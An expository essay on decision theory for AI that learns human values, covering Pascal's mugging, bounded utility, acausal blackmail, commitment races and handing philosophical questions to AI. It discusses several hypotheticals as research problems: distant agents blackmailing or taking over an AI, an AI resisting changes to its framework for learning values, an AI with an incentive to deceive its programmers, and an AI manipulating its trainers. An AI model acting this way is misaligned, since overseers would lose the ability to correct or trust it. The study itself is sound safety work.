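Designers who chose logical decision theory would still have trouble programming it. To evaluate an action, the AI must suppose that its algorithm produces an output that it may not actually produce. This is like supposing that 91 is prime and asking what else would be different. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether the supposition should also apply to a program that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or to one that makes the same choice only 98% of the time. Nobody has a satisfactory general answer.

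Arbital describes two partial methods. One adds logical facts to a diagram of causes and effects, but nobody has a general procedure for drawing the diagrams. The other lets the AI look for proofs about what follows from its choices, but gives strange results in some cases. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that they don't explain how to work out what such suppositions imply. Arbital replies that philosophers have often treated causal "what if" questions as equally self-evident. That is a fair reply to philosophers, but it gives a programmer nothing to implement.

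Reflective stability is easier to study. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which several kinds of updateless agent would keep their properties as they change over time. This stability is an advantage over causal decision theory only if the properties are worth keeping, since an updateless agent that kept a bad prior forever would also be stable.

Logical agents do not always do better than causal ones, either. Suppose 90% of a population are logical agents and 10% are causal, nobody can tell which are which, and everyone plays the prisoner's dilemma with a random partner. The logical agents cooperate, because they would get only 1 each if they all defected. They average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The causal agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

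Two logical agents may also do badly against each other. In the ultimatum game over $10, each wants to commit irrevocably to demanding $9.99, and if both do, neither gets anything. *Ultimatum Game* reports that nobody has derived a formal solution, but describes an informal one that Yudkowsky suggested. A responder who thinks $5 is fair accepts any offer of at least $5, and accepts lower offers just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. It would accept $4 about 83% of the time, so a proposer who tried to keep $6 would average slightly less than $5. People in experiments are harsher, accepting 79% of $4 offers and only 20% of $1 offers. But the suggested policy needs a figure for what is fair, and an AI that is still working out human values may not have one.

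## Blackmail and Pascal's mugging while values are still unknown

A responder in the ultimatum game can check that there is $10 to divide. An AI that multiplies payoffs by probabilities may also give things up to a stranger who has nothing, if he describes a large enough payoff. Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his example, a man demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that people should act as if God exists, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. The mugger's numbers are finite, so nobody can dismiss the problem as a confusion about infinity.

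### How a short claim can promise so much

Suppose a stranger asks the AI to drain the wetland, and promises in return to save 10^100 lives with his powers. Draining it costs 50, and each life is worth 1. If it takes 30 bits to describe a world in which he is telling the truth, the universal prior gives that world a weight of about 2^−30, or one in a billion. The AI's expected gain is

2^−30 × 10^100 − 50 ≈ 9 × 10^90

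The wetland makes no visible difference to the result.

Thirty bits is probably far too few. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky points out that "powers from outside the universe" is short in English, but a full description would have to include the laws of the stranger's universe and the state of mind that led him to make the offer. If this takes more than 332 bits, the probability is below 10^−100 and the AI expects to save less than one life. But the stranger can name a larger number, such as a googolplex, or 10^(10^100), which takes very little extra code to define. If the whole claim now takes 420 bits, its probability is about 10^−126, and multiplying a googolplex by that removes only 126 of its 10^100 zeros.

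The chance that the stranger will save those people if the AI obeys could be offset by the chance that he will kill them instead, but the two would have to cancel almost exactly, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why they should. In the 30-bit example, an imbalance of one part in a trillion would still leave an expected gain of about 10^79 lives.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a version in which the mugger offers a reward and gets Pascal to state a probability before naming the amount. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will deliver whatever he promises. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected return is 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Yudkowsky thinks these numbers are too small to show the real difficulty, since he would give such a stranger less than one chance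 in 10^18. On this view, Pascal's mistake was to assign too high a probability, but no fixed probability would have protected him from a large enough offer.

An AI can face the same problem without a mugger, because its prior already includes programs that describe enormous payoffs. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, Peter de Blanc (2009) proves that if an agent has a prior like Solomonoff's and a computable utility function with no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. This leaves the agent no basis for preferring one policy to another. The largest number that a program of a given length can print grows faster than any computable function of the length, while the prior's weights shrink at a computable rate. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore each change the expected utility sum by at least 1, up or down, so the sum does not converge.

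The theorem covers agents that care about their own perceptions. An AI that extrapolates human values should care about the outside world, so the theorem might not apply to it, although de Blanc thinks the argument may extend to other utility functions.

### Bounds, penalties and cutoffs

The simplest fix is to bound utility. De Blanc's earlier *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, in a similar setting, a computable utility function has well-defined expected values exactly when it is bounded. However, a bound doesn't protect the AI from every mugger. If nothing can be worth more than 10^15, the 30-bit claim may still be worth about 930,000, so the AI drains the wetland, but a 420-bit claim is worth practically nothing, whatever number the stranger names.

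Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain the drawback of a bound in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and he keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and lower the probability only slightly, to 99.9% of its previous value. After 50,000 trades she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and she dies that night.

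To avoid this, she has to refuse at least one trade no matter how much the devil adds to the payoff, which Beckstead and Thomas call *timidity*. Being willing to give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something large enough is *recklessness*. The only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. For an agent that maximizes expected value, timidity amounts to having a bound on how valuable an outcome can be.

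Timidity also has odd consequences. Suppose a distant galaxy that we can't affect may already be full of happy people. One project here has a tiny probability of creating some lives, and another has a trillion times that probability of creating a trillion times as many. A timid agent may see no advantage in the second project if it would succeed only when the distant galaxy is full, because value is then already close to its limit. It seems strange that people in a galaxy we can't affect should make such a difference to the choice.

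Yudkowsky prefers to adjust the probabilities with a *leverage penalty*, which is based on an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. If the fate of N people depends on one decision, at most a few of them can be the person who makes it. An observer should therefore assign a probability of only about 1/N to being that person. Multiplying this probability by N lives gives roughly one expected life, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

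An AI that applied the penalty strictly would be stuck with its prior, like the agent that believed in Hell. Suppose the mugger opens a fiery gap in the sky and shows himself at the controls of our universe. To overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, the AI would need about 10^100 bits of evidence, which no sensor could deliver. It would also have to reject a well-confirmed theory of physics if the theory implied that our descendants could create a googolplex people.

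Yudkowsky found a milder interpretation, in which the AI accepts that it will never believe the mugger but still lets evidence affect the expected value. If the gap in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest than when he is lying, the AI expects to save about a billion lives by paying him, whatever number he named. It will then pay him if the evidence is strong, but not just because he names a large number. Less extreme stakes would cause no trouble. If the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life, Yudkowsky puts the prior probability of being among the people who determine its fate at about 10^−68, and 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that.

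The leverage penalty also needs a complexity penalty, because otherwise the AI would add up infinitely many possible offers worth about one life each. Yudkowsky called this combination his best current idea, but he considered the problem wide open and worried about the combination's implications for anthropic questions. UDASSA would impose a similar penalty if it took log₂ N bits to pick one observer out of N. But a description like "the person the mugger approached" may take far fewer bits, which would remove most of the penalty.

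Another option is to ignore tiny probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) argues for this but accepts that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Beckstead and Thomas object that the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Christiano's formula adds up complete possible worlds, each with a minuscule probability, so an AI that used it with a simple cutoff would ignore everything. The AI could instead rank outcomes by value and ignore only the extreme ends, but Beckstead and Thomas find that this leads to an especially implausible form of timidity. An AI that makes many decisions would also have to judge them together, because if it ignores a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster a billion times, the chance of a disaster is about 63%.

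### Not knowing whether values have a limit

Designers who choose a bound for the AI's utility function take a position on what people value. Total utilitarians think a trillion happy lives are a thousand times as good as a billion, while some other people think the value of extra lives levels off. The AI has to learn the answer from the idealized process, and until it does, it will be unsure whether its own utility function has a limit.

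Suppose it has two candidates for U. In the limited candidate, nothing is worth more than 1,000. In the unlimited candidate, each life is worth 1, however many there are. The AI is 99% sure of the limited one, and draining the wetland costs 50 in both. With the 30-bit claim, which keeps the numbers short, the expected values of obeying the stranger are:

- limited candidate: 2^−30 × 1,000 − 50 ≈ −50
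- unlimited candidate: 2^−30 × 10^100 − 50 ≈ 9 × 10^90
- the AI's estimate: 0.99 × (−50) + 0.01 × 9 × 10^90 ≈ 9 × 10^88

The AI obeys, although it is almost certain that people would want it to refuse. Learning more about them would hardly help. Even if it learned enough to give the unlimited candidate only one chance in a trillion, it would still expect a gain of about 10^79. It would refuse only if that chance fell below roughly one in 10^89, and the stranger could then name a larger number.

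The calculation assumes that a unit of value means the same thing in both candidates, but neither specifies how to convert its units into the other's. Choosing a different conversion rate wouldn't solve the problem. If the AI divided all the unlimited candidate's values by 10^95, this stranger would fail, but another would succeed by promising 10^200 lives.

This difficulty also arises in work on moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is right. The most influential proposal treats moral theories like factual hypotheses and weights the value each theory assigns to an action by one's confidence in that theory. *Fanaticism* is the view that even a tiny chance of a good outcome is better than a certain moderate good, provided the outcome is good enough. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, illustrates it with a choice between saving one life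 for certain and a lottery that will probably do worse but has a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who handles moral uncertainty by expected utility and has any confidence in a reckless theory must be reckless too. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, draws a similar conclusion.

Some philosophers would instead use a bargaining procedure that gives each theory influence in proportion to one's confidence in it. The AI might then devote 1% of its resources to long shots on behalf of the unlimited candidate, and the wetland would probably be safe. This also avoids the need for an exchange rate. But in Christiano's scheme the definition picks out exactly one U, so the AI is uncertain about a fact, and taking an expected value is the normal way to handle that. If people's reflective values had no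 limit, people might object to the compromise.

Designers could also require the modelled people to express U on a scale from 0 to 1. This would rule out the unlimited candidate before the people had considered it. If they would have endorsed it, the AI would pass up gambles they wanted it to take. That is a real loss, but it seems much better than having the AI obey whoever claims the largest stakes.

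Without a limit like this, the AI might never reach a verdict. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible, and who must divide their resources between building a utopia and looking for infinite value anyway. If any chance of an infinite payoff outweighed every finite payoff, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search and never stop. An AI with 1% confidence in unlimited values could search for enormous payoffs in the same way.

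### Threats that depend on a prediction

Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, so an AI could handle him by refusing all threats. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) makes this point and treats Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers a reward, as a separate problem. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AI might rewrite its utility function to make itself immune to such threats. An AI meant to pursue people's reflective values would be giving up its task if it rewrote its utility function, but it could adopt a policy of refusing threats.

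Such a policy removes the reason to make threats. Suppose a distant agent wants the AI to use some resources on its behalf. If the AI agreed, it would lose 10 and the agent would gain 10. If it refused, the agent could punish it, perhaps by creating people who suffer. The punishment would be as bad for the AI as losing 100, and the agent would lose 1 by carrying it out.

| | AI would give in | AI would refuse |
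|---|---|---|
| Agent threatens | AI −10, agent +10 | AI −100, agent −1 |
| Agent doesn't threaten | AI 0, agent 0 | AI 0, agent 0 |

In *acausal blackmail* the two never communicate. The AI works out that the agent would punish a refusal, and the agent works out how the AI will respond to that. If the agent predicts that the AI will give in, it gains 10 by adopting the policy of punishment. If it predicts a refusal, it doesn't adopt the policy, because it would lose 1 and gain nothing. An AI that predictably refuses therefore ends up with 0, rather than the −10 it would get by predictably giving in.

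Mistaken predictions weaken this defence. If the agent predicts wrongly with probability e, an AI that refuses loses 100e on average, and one that gives in loses 10 × (1 − e). Refusing is better only if e is below 1/11, or about 9%. That might be easy to achieve, but the limit falls as the threat grows. If the punishment were a loss of 10^100 instead of 100, e would have to be below about 10^−99, and no predictor is likely to be that reliable. An AI that gave some weight to unlimited values would therefore abandon its policy of refusing once the threat was large enough, and a blackmailer who understood this would make a large threat.

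Refusing also fails against an agent that commits to punishing refusals without first predicting who will refuse. The agent gains 10 from each victim who gives in and loses 1 on each who refuses, so it profits if more than one victim in eleven gives in. An AI that refuses then loses 100 because enough other AIs give in. If nearly all AIs refused, the agent would lose by committing, but a single AI can't bring that about unless the others reason as it does.

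An AI that refuses threats must also be able to recognize them. In a LessWrong discussion of blackmail and Christiano's scheme, one participant doubted that blackmail could be defined separately from ordinary bargaining, and suspected that the word mostly expresses how it feels to face a very unfair opponent. Suppose a distant agent will fill a galaxy with strange minds unless the AI meets its demands. This is ordinary bargaining if the agent wants the minds for their own sake, but blackmail if it chose them only because the AI would give in to prevent them. To tell which, the AI has to work out what the agent would have done if nobody could ever have met its demands. An AI that hasn't finished extrapolating human values may also not know whether people would think the minds a tragedy or be glad of them, so it may not know whether there is a threat to refuse.

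Extrapolated values might also lead the AI to make threats. In 2010, LessWrong user Roko suggested that a future AI built to carry out coherent extrapolated volition might punish people who foresaw it but did not do enough to help create it. Yudkowsky banned the topic from the site. One reason to doubt the scenario, given in the table, is that an AI gains nothing by punishing people whom the threat would not have influenced. But the definition of coherent extrapolated volition does not forbid threats. A commenter in the later discussion asked whether people would want an AI to blackmail Alice for a dollar if that would save Bob from some suffering, and it isn't obvious what they would say on reflection.

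### Commitment races

If committing first is an advantage, each side has a reason to commit before thinking much, which leads to a *commitment race*. This is dangerous because two agents may make incompatible commitments, as the two logical agents do when both demand $9.99 out of $10, and because an agent that commits early does so when it knows least.

Waiting also has risks. Wei Dai has warned that an AI could weaken its bargaining position by simulating another agent for too long. Suppose the AI simulates a distant agent in detail to see what deal that agent would accept. The agent can foresee this, and can also foresee that once the AI sees a firm commitment, the AI will have to choose between accepting the agent's terms and getting nothing. The agent therefore has a reason to commit to accepting only a deal that favours it. If the AI had stopped its simulation earlier, such a commitment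 might not have affected it, and the agent would have had less reason to make one. The AI may therefore do better by knowing less about the other agent, even though more information about the other side rarely hurts in ordinary decisions.

An AI that is extrapolating values is at a disadvantage in a race like this, because it needs a long time to find out what people want, and until then it doesn't know which deals are good for them. It might commit to trading away every wetland for computing power, then discover that people treasure wetlands. But if it waits until it knows, other agents may already have made commitments designed to exploit slow thinkers. How serious this problem is depends on whether many distant agents make such commitments, and there is no evidence either way.

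### Threatening the people who write the goal

A blackmailer could also target the people in Christiano's idealized process. They may well think about distant agents, and they can simulate those agents far more thoroughly than any real AI could. If a distant agent predicts that they would give in, it can threaten to harm something they care about unless they write a utility function that serves it. This could happen even if nobody has deceived them or replaced them with impostors. The AI's own policy of refusing blackmail would not help, because the threat would already have determined U, the utility function the AI is trying to maximize.

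In the same LessWrong discussion, a participant said they had an objection to Christiano's scheme based on threats of this kind, and that Christiano agreed it was serious. Nobody spelled out the objection because of the ban. Yudkowsky said that blackmail could let a distant attacker take over an AI whose designers had not planned for it, and that nobody yet knew how to describe an equilibrium without blackmail.

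A defender replied that the modelled people could decline to bargain until they were ready, since they could notice any problem that we can notice now. He was more worried that the AI would lose a bargaining game and effectively stop trying to find out what the people wanted. His answer is reasonable for a small, careful team, but the people would have to agree not to bargain before any of them looked too closely at a distant agent, and keep to that agreement through a reflection that might last thousands of years. Any colleagues or copies they created would also give a blackmailer more people to target.

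### Revising commitments, removing the harm, and waiting

*Open-minded updatelessness* is a proposal for keeping the advantages of early commitment without being bound by early ignorance. Suppose an AI fears conflict so much that it commits to accepting nearly any offer. Later it thinks of Yudkowsky's policy for the ultimatum game, which makes unfair offers unprofitable. An ordinary updateless agent might be stuck with its first plan, but an open-minded one may revise it after discovering a hypothesis it had not considered or a better principle for choosing its prior. It asks what it would have planned at the beginning if it had known this. Learning that an opponent has already made a harsh demand doesn't count as such a discovery, so the opponent gains nothing by making the demand first.

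It is hard to say in advance which changes of mind count as improvements. An AI might promise to do whatever the wisest version of its original self would have wanted, and define "wisest" by the probabilities and hypotheses it uses now. If it later rejected that whole way of reasoning, its promise would still bind it to the old one. The proposal also would not stop the AI that drains a wetland for the sake of worlds it knows are not real, because learning that people treasure the wetland is ordinary evidence.

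A *safe Pareto improvement* makes failed bargaining less harmful without changing how the two sides bargain. They agree that the distant agent will replace any punishment it would have carried out with something harmless, such as deleting a worthless file. In return, the AI gives in exactly as often as it would have to the real threat. The agent spends no resources on punishing, and an AI that refuses a threat made by mistake loses 0 instead of 100. Neither side does worse than before, whatever strategies they would have used.

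This would be a large gain if threats sometimes led to real suffering, but it doesn't protect an AI that would have given in. It also requires the AI to bargain as it would have if the other side had been unwilling to make the agreement, which is another counterfactual that logical decision theory still has no general method for evaluating. The AI must also know what people would regard as harmless, although a deleted file is a fairly safe choice.

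The last option is to postpone all reasoning about distant agents until the AI knows much more about people's values. A distant blackmailer cannot influence an AI that never works out what the blackmailer would do. In a discussion with Dai, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that people would be able to do many centuries' worth of thinking before they had to get such philosophical questions right. He expected that technological change would eventually make philosophical errors catastrophic. Dai was less confident that people would have so long, because AIs that kept consulting people would have to compete with ones that didn't, and new technologies might let one group decide the future early.

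Waiting, like a ban on thinking about simulators, is easier for an AI with a limited job than for the modelled people. Waiting also doesn't stop Pascal's mugger, who can appear before the AI is ready. If the AI assigns even 1% probability to unlimited values, it can always imagine a payoff so large that it would lose too much by waiting, so the designers would have to make the delay a rule that the AI's estimates of value cannot override.

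## Delegating decision theory and priors to the AI

A delay helps only if somebody uses it to answer the questions the AI has put off. Christiano proposed leaving these questions to the idealized process too. People who reflected for as long as they needed could settle which decision theory is right and which priors to use, as well as what is worth wanting, so the designers wouldn't have to.

### Scoring actions instead of worlds

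In his Arbital essay, Christiano replaces U(w), the score people would give a possible world after idealized reflection, with a score for an action:

U′(a) = how good people would judge action *a* to be, after idealized reflection

The AI takes the action with the highest expected score, E[U′(a)]. The definition no longer includes the unexplained do(a) or the probabilities of worlds, because people who judge an action must decide for themselves how it is connected with outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, their score for taking only box B already includes their opinion about whether that is the rational choice.

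Christiano expected an AI to work on these questions at least as well as he could, and to behave sensibly until it had answers, as he would. He saw no reason why U′, which evaluates actions, should be harder to define than U, which evaluates possible worlds. He thought U′ might even be easier, because a possible world is so large that people might have to become very different to evaluate it, while an action is closer to their ordinary experience. He also thought that a program able to estimate E[U(w) | do(a)], however that is defined, could probably estimate E[U′(a)] too.

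He admitted that this feels like cheating. The AI still has to reason about what its actions would lead to, and no new definition can remove that difficulty. But the designers avoid the risk of committing to a wrong definition of the expected value.

People must understand an action's consequences to judge it, which could be a problem, but Christiano thought it was a minor one. If the AI can't foresee that people would like an action because of some obscure consequence, their liking it can't affect what the AI does. The reflection therefore only has to be as wise as the AI, and anyone willing to let the reflection decide the whole future has already made a stronger assumption than that.

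Christiano was less sure about the AI's internal structure. Maximizing the expected value of the world might be a useful way to organize a complicated system, and he couldn't tell whether maximizing E[U′(a)] would work as well. A component that orders materials for a factory can evaluate its orders by how they will change the world, but it is less clear how it should evaluate them if only the AI's actions have scores. Christiano considered this the best reason to study decision theory now, but he thought the case for doing so was weaker than people often assume, and he was not convinced that delegation would fail.

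### What the AI must still do for itself

Written out, the new expected value is

E[U′(a)] = Σ v × P(U′(a) = v)

The sum runs over the possible scores *v*, and P is the AI's probability that people would give the action that score. The AI needs a prior to calculate this probability, and "take the action with the highest expected score" is itself a decision rule. Delegation removes a commitment by the designers, but the AI still needs a working estimator.

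| | What reflection can settle | What the AI needs at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | how likely different worlds are | how likely different verdicts are |
| Decision theory | how an action is connected with outcomes | how to act on uncertain verdicts |
| Anthropic uncertainty | how to count observers | a guess about whose verdict it should follow |
| Logical uncertainty | what counts as a good estimate | a way to estimate a reflection it can't run |

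The change can make a large difference in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that people would endorse causal decision theory on reflection, and gives logical decision theory the other 10%. It counts in thousands of dollars and thinks box B has an even chance of being full. Causal judges would score taking box B alone at 500 and taking both boxes at 501. Logical judges would score them at 1,000 and 1. The expected scores are:

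- box B alone: 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 550
- both boxes: 0.9 × 501 + 0.1 × 1 = 451

The AI takes only box B, although it is nearly certain that people would disapprove. It would do so given any chance above one in a thousand that they preferred the logical theory. That seems reasonable here, because the causal judges think the mistake costs only $1,000. But the same arithmetic favours whichever theory implies the largest stakes. On some theories, the AI's choice also settles the choices of a trillion copies elsewhere, so a one-in-a-billion chance that people would accept such a theory could outweigh everything else by a thousand to one. The AI is therefore vulnerable to a version of Pascal's mugging in which the mugger offers an argument about decision theory instead of a promise of lives.

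The question of how to interpret do(a) also returns here, because the AI has to decide whether its own choice is evidence about the verdict. Suppose people have reviewed the AI's past choices and endorsed 95% of them. The AI directly estimates a 20% chance that they would treasure the wetland, so with the usual payoffs of 10 and −50 it expects −2 from draining it. An evidential AI might reason that if it drains the wetland, this will probably be another of its good choices, and so expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7. An AI that understood its own reasons would see that choosing to drain gave it no new evidence about wetlands. But whether the AI sees this depends on how well the starting estimator works, and the definition of U′ doesn't ensure it.

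### A bad rule that gets corrected, and one that doesn't

Suppose an AI starts with causal decision theory and has to play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. It gives odds of 19 to 1 that, after full reflection, people would judge defecting to be right. To learn more, it asks panels of people to study the question for a month. It assumes that a panel has an 80% chance of favouring cooperation if people would favour it after full reflection, and a 20% chance if they would favour defection.

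Three panels in a row favour cooperation. Each such result is four times as likely if people would favour cooperation after full reflection than if they would not, so together the three results multiply the odds by 4³ = 64, bringing them to 64:19 in favour of cooperation. The AI now thinks there is a 77% chance that people would want it to cooperate. Under either view, people would score the action they favoured one point above the other, so the AI chooses the action they are more likely to favour and cooperates.

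A causal AI trying to maximize its own payoff would defect however many panels it consulted, because it would still treat the copy's choice as fixed. The AI with U′ avoids this because it uses its causal rule only to pick the higher score, and the score already includes people's opinion of the copy, so delegation works here as Christiano hoped.

Suppose another AI has the same prior and sees the same panels, but treats causal decision theory as part of what it means to reason well. When a panel favours cooperation, this AI concludes that the panel has made a mistake. It considers a panel's answer equally likely whichever way idealized reflection would go, so its odds stay at 19 to 1 however many panels it sees. It defects, and so does its copy. It may predict every panel's answer correctly, and so never see a failed prediction that would reveal a problem.

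If designers told the AI to count every panel, it would have to include panels that were drunk, exhausted or manipulated, and it could get any verdict it wanted by choosing what to show the panels. To use the evidence, the AI needs a standard for good reflection before the reflection can supply one.

### Knowing what to ask for

In a 2012 comment, Yudkowsky objected to handing philosophy to an AI. He thought it very unreliable to expect a program to answer a philosophical question that its makers couldn't answer themselves, though he didn't claim it was impossible in principle. He argued that such questions are hard because nobody knows which procedure gives the right answer, not because the calculation is too long for a human mind. If we knew the procedure, we could probably find the answer ourselves with fairly little computing power. He compared the idea to claiming to have written a program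 that would solve free will in a thousand years of processor time.

Christiano can reply that his procedure is to let people think. People invented probability theory without a procedure for inventing it, and a faithful model of people might make further progress in the same way. This is a good reply if the model is faithful and the conditions for its reflection are right. But Yudkowsky's objection still applies to an AI that has to decide which conditions are right.

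Soares and Fallenstein think people can safely delegate only some tasks to an AI. An AI with poor computer vision can still help improve it, because seeing better is useful for almost any goal. But an AI that has an incentive to deceive its programmers can't be trusted to remove that incentive. Soares and Fallenstein also think people need to understand a crucial task before they delegate it. Somebody who knows probability theory could ask an AI for faster approximations to ideal Bayesian reasoning. Without that knowledge, they would have to ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would have trouble telling whether the AI had answered the right question.

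Soares and Fallenstein want an account of good decisions like the one Claude Shannon gave for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows from the last, while no chess position determines the next move. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could choose moves by searching a tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too large to search in practice, but his account showed what a practical program should approximate.

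They don't expect intelligence to make up for the lack of a good decision rule. Causal reasoning and other unsatisfactory methods seem powerful enough to support a superintelligence, they argue, so an AI could become extremely capable while using a bad rule. If it got there by modifying itself, the result would depend entirely on how well the original AI reasoned about those modifications. An AI that is uncertain about values and learns them from people would still have an incentive to resist changes to its framework for learning them, even if that framework was flawed. The AI that dismisses the panels is in this position, because it judges any new standard by its present ones and concludes that the change would only lead it to make mistakes.

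Soares and Fallenstein accept that early AIs could do some of the work if people can trust their research, and want people to concentrate on what a minimal reliable system needs. Their disagreement with Christiano is therefore mostly about how much such a system needs. Predicting what panels will say is like computer vision, because an AI will get better at it for many other reasons. But an AI with a bad standard for deciding which panels to listen to may have no reason to improve that standard, so this problem is more like removing an incentive to deceive.

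### Where the starting attitudes come from

A *wisdom concept* helps determine what would count as a catastrophic mistake, but nobody can objectively check who is right about it. Priors, anthropic rules and decision theories are all examples. The argument for thinking about wisdom concepts early is that the first AIs trusted with them will pass their attitudes on to later ones. Those attitudes might not be ones people would endorse, even if the AI obeys people and does excellent work on questions with checkable answers.

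In a story that illustrates the difficulty, two copies of an aligned AI discuss whether to bargain with distant superintelligences. The first estimates a probability of 0.213 that a certain kind of superintelligence makes decisions the same way it does. The second asks why it trusts the principles behind that number. The first answers that those principles have worked well before, but "working well" presupposes a standard of success, which is what they disagree about. They consider asking more copies of themselves, and then looking up their developers' old opinions and idealizing those, but then they discover that they don't know what "idealize" means, and the definition of U′ uses the same word.

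Carlsmith's January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* also starts from the idea that AIs will face philosophical questions people can't answer for them. According to a summary on the EA Forum, Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to be *able* to do philosophy as people would on reflection, and thinks the main challenge is making them *disposed* to do it. The AI that predicts every panel correctly and then ignores them all is an example of one that has the ability but lacks the disposition.

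Wei Dai has long worked on this problem, which he calls metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, how people do it, and how to program an AI to do it. His *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) asks why people are any good at philosophy. Within a few centuries they went from no concept of probability to inventing the universal prior and then finding reasons to doubt it, although evolution can't have selected their ancestors for this. An AI that maximized expected utility under a universal prior could be highly intelligent and never realize that the prior was wrong. Dai considered three explanations: that nearly all minds can do philosophy and such maximizers are an exception, that evolution produced the ability as a side effect of something else, or that people were lucky. He couldn't tell which was right. Delegation looks much safer if nearly all minds have the ability than if people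 got it by luck.

Dai would prefer an early AI to solve decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy, because any theory that people choose now may have a flaw that other agents can exploit. He therefore thinks it could be dangerous to put superhuman amounts of computing into anything except philosophy until that philosophy recommends otherwise. But he also considers bad philosophy a serious risk. He is more afraid that an AI would make a subtler mistake, such as simulating a rival for too long, than that it would settle on causal decision theory (CDT) or the Son-of-CDT that a CDT agent would build.

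His position avoids an early commitment to a theory, but the AI still needs some rule for acting while it works on philosophy. It has to protect its computers, decide which questions to study first, and avoid working out what a blackmailer would do. A participant in a discussion of Dai's views suggested that it avoid actions that make sense only on a decision theory people might reject. This rule would have stopped the updateless AI from draining the wetland for the sake of worlds it knew weren't real. The rule helps less when some theories also count doing nothing as a mistake, as they may in a commitment race.

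In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai describes what four people had told him about the problem, mostly in private. The first expected the first aligned AI to get far ahead of its rivals, quickly upload human minds and defer to the uploads on philosophical questions. The second had an unpublished method they were fairly sure would work. The third kept the problem in the back of their mind, and the fourth thought it important but was better suited to other work. Dai concluded that humanity was far from having the matter under control. A critic replied that there might be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, and that people reason badly without regular feedback from the practical world. Another participant answered that if there is no correct way, people have all the more reason to decide which ways they endorse before they defer to agents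 smarter than themselves. That answer is persuasive for value extrapolation, because if the question has no correct answer, a very intelligent AI has no special advantage in finding one that people would accept.

### Training AIs to be better philosophers

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is more optimistic about delegation and thinks there is about a 60% chance that AIs could in principle answer important moral questions correctly. One proposal is to train AIs in stages. People can often recognize better philosophy than they can produce, so human philosophers could train AIs somewhat more competent than themselves, and those AIs could then train the next generation. Graders would assess the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion.

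Another proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. The developers would test these systems on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then put the uncheckable questions to whichever system did best.

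Bentham's Bulldog concedes that careful reflection may only make beliefs more coherent, so a reasoner that starts in the wrong place may stay wrong. The ladder might lead to both an ideal Kantian and an equally skilled ideal utilitarian. Shulman's test might also fail to separate the theories that matter here. Suppose two AIs forecast the weather and prove theorems equally well, but one would defect against its copy and the other would cooperate. They would get the same score, because neither task depends on how an AI acts toward its copy.

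Developers could add games against copies and predictors to the test, and the AI that cooperated would earn more. But a causal theorist would say that earning more in such a game doesn't show that a choice was rational. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues more generally that one can't choose a decision theory or a set of beliefs just by asking which performs best, because the dispute is partly about what it means to perform well under uncertainty. Avoiding strategies that are worse in every case still leaves many strategies to choose from. Relying on what worked in the past assumes that past success predicts future success, which a record of success can't justify by itself. A commenter on the Forethought site, where the proposals appeared, suggested also asking whether the AIs' basic philosophical norms are plausible in their own right. That is sensible,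 but it brings people's philosophical judgement back into the process.

Both proposals would probably still produce better philosophers than choosing an AI at random. They can remove careless reasoning and expose disagreements among capable AIs. An AI that knew other capable AIs disagreed with it would have a reason to put off irreversible decisions.

### Deciding which opinions to trust

*Legitimate Deliberation* proposes that AIs should learn to recognize good reasoning, instead of trying to learn human values directly. It starts from a definition of trust. Alice *endorses* Bob's opinion about a claim X if, on learning his probability, she would expect to adopt it:

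P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = p) = p

A well-known principle of rationality requires people to endorse their own future opinions in this way. Real people shouldn't always do so, because they sometimes forget things or get drunk. The essay uses "legitimacy" to mean whatever makes an opinion deserve endorsement.

If an AI endorsed everything it would later believe, and expected its trainers to conclude on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it would shut down on Tuesday. In this respect it would be easy to correct, because it would act on people's conclusions before they reached them. But if it could manipulate its trainers into approving of the manipulation, it would endorse that approval too. The essay proposes training the AI to endorse future beliefs only to the extent that they come from legitimate feedback, so that it gives no weight to conclusions obtained by manipulation.

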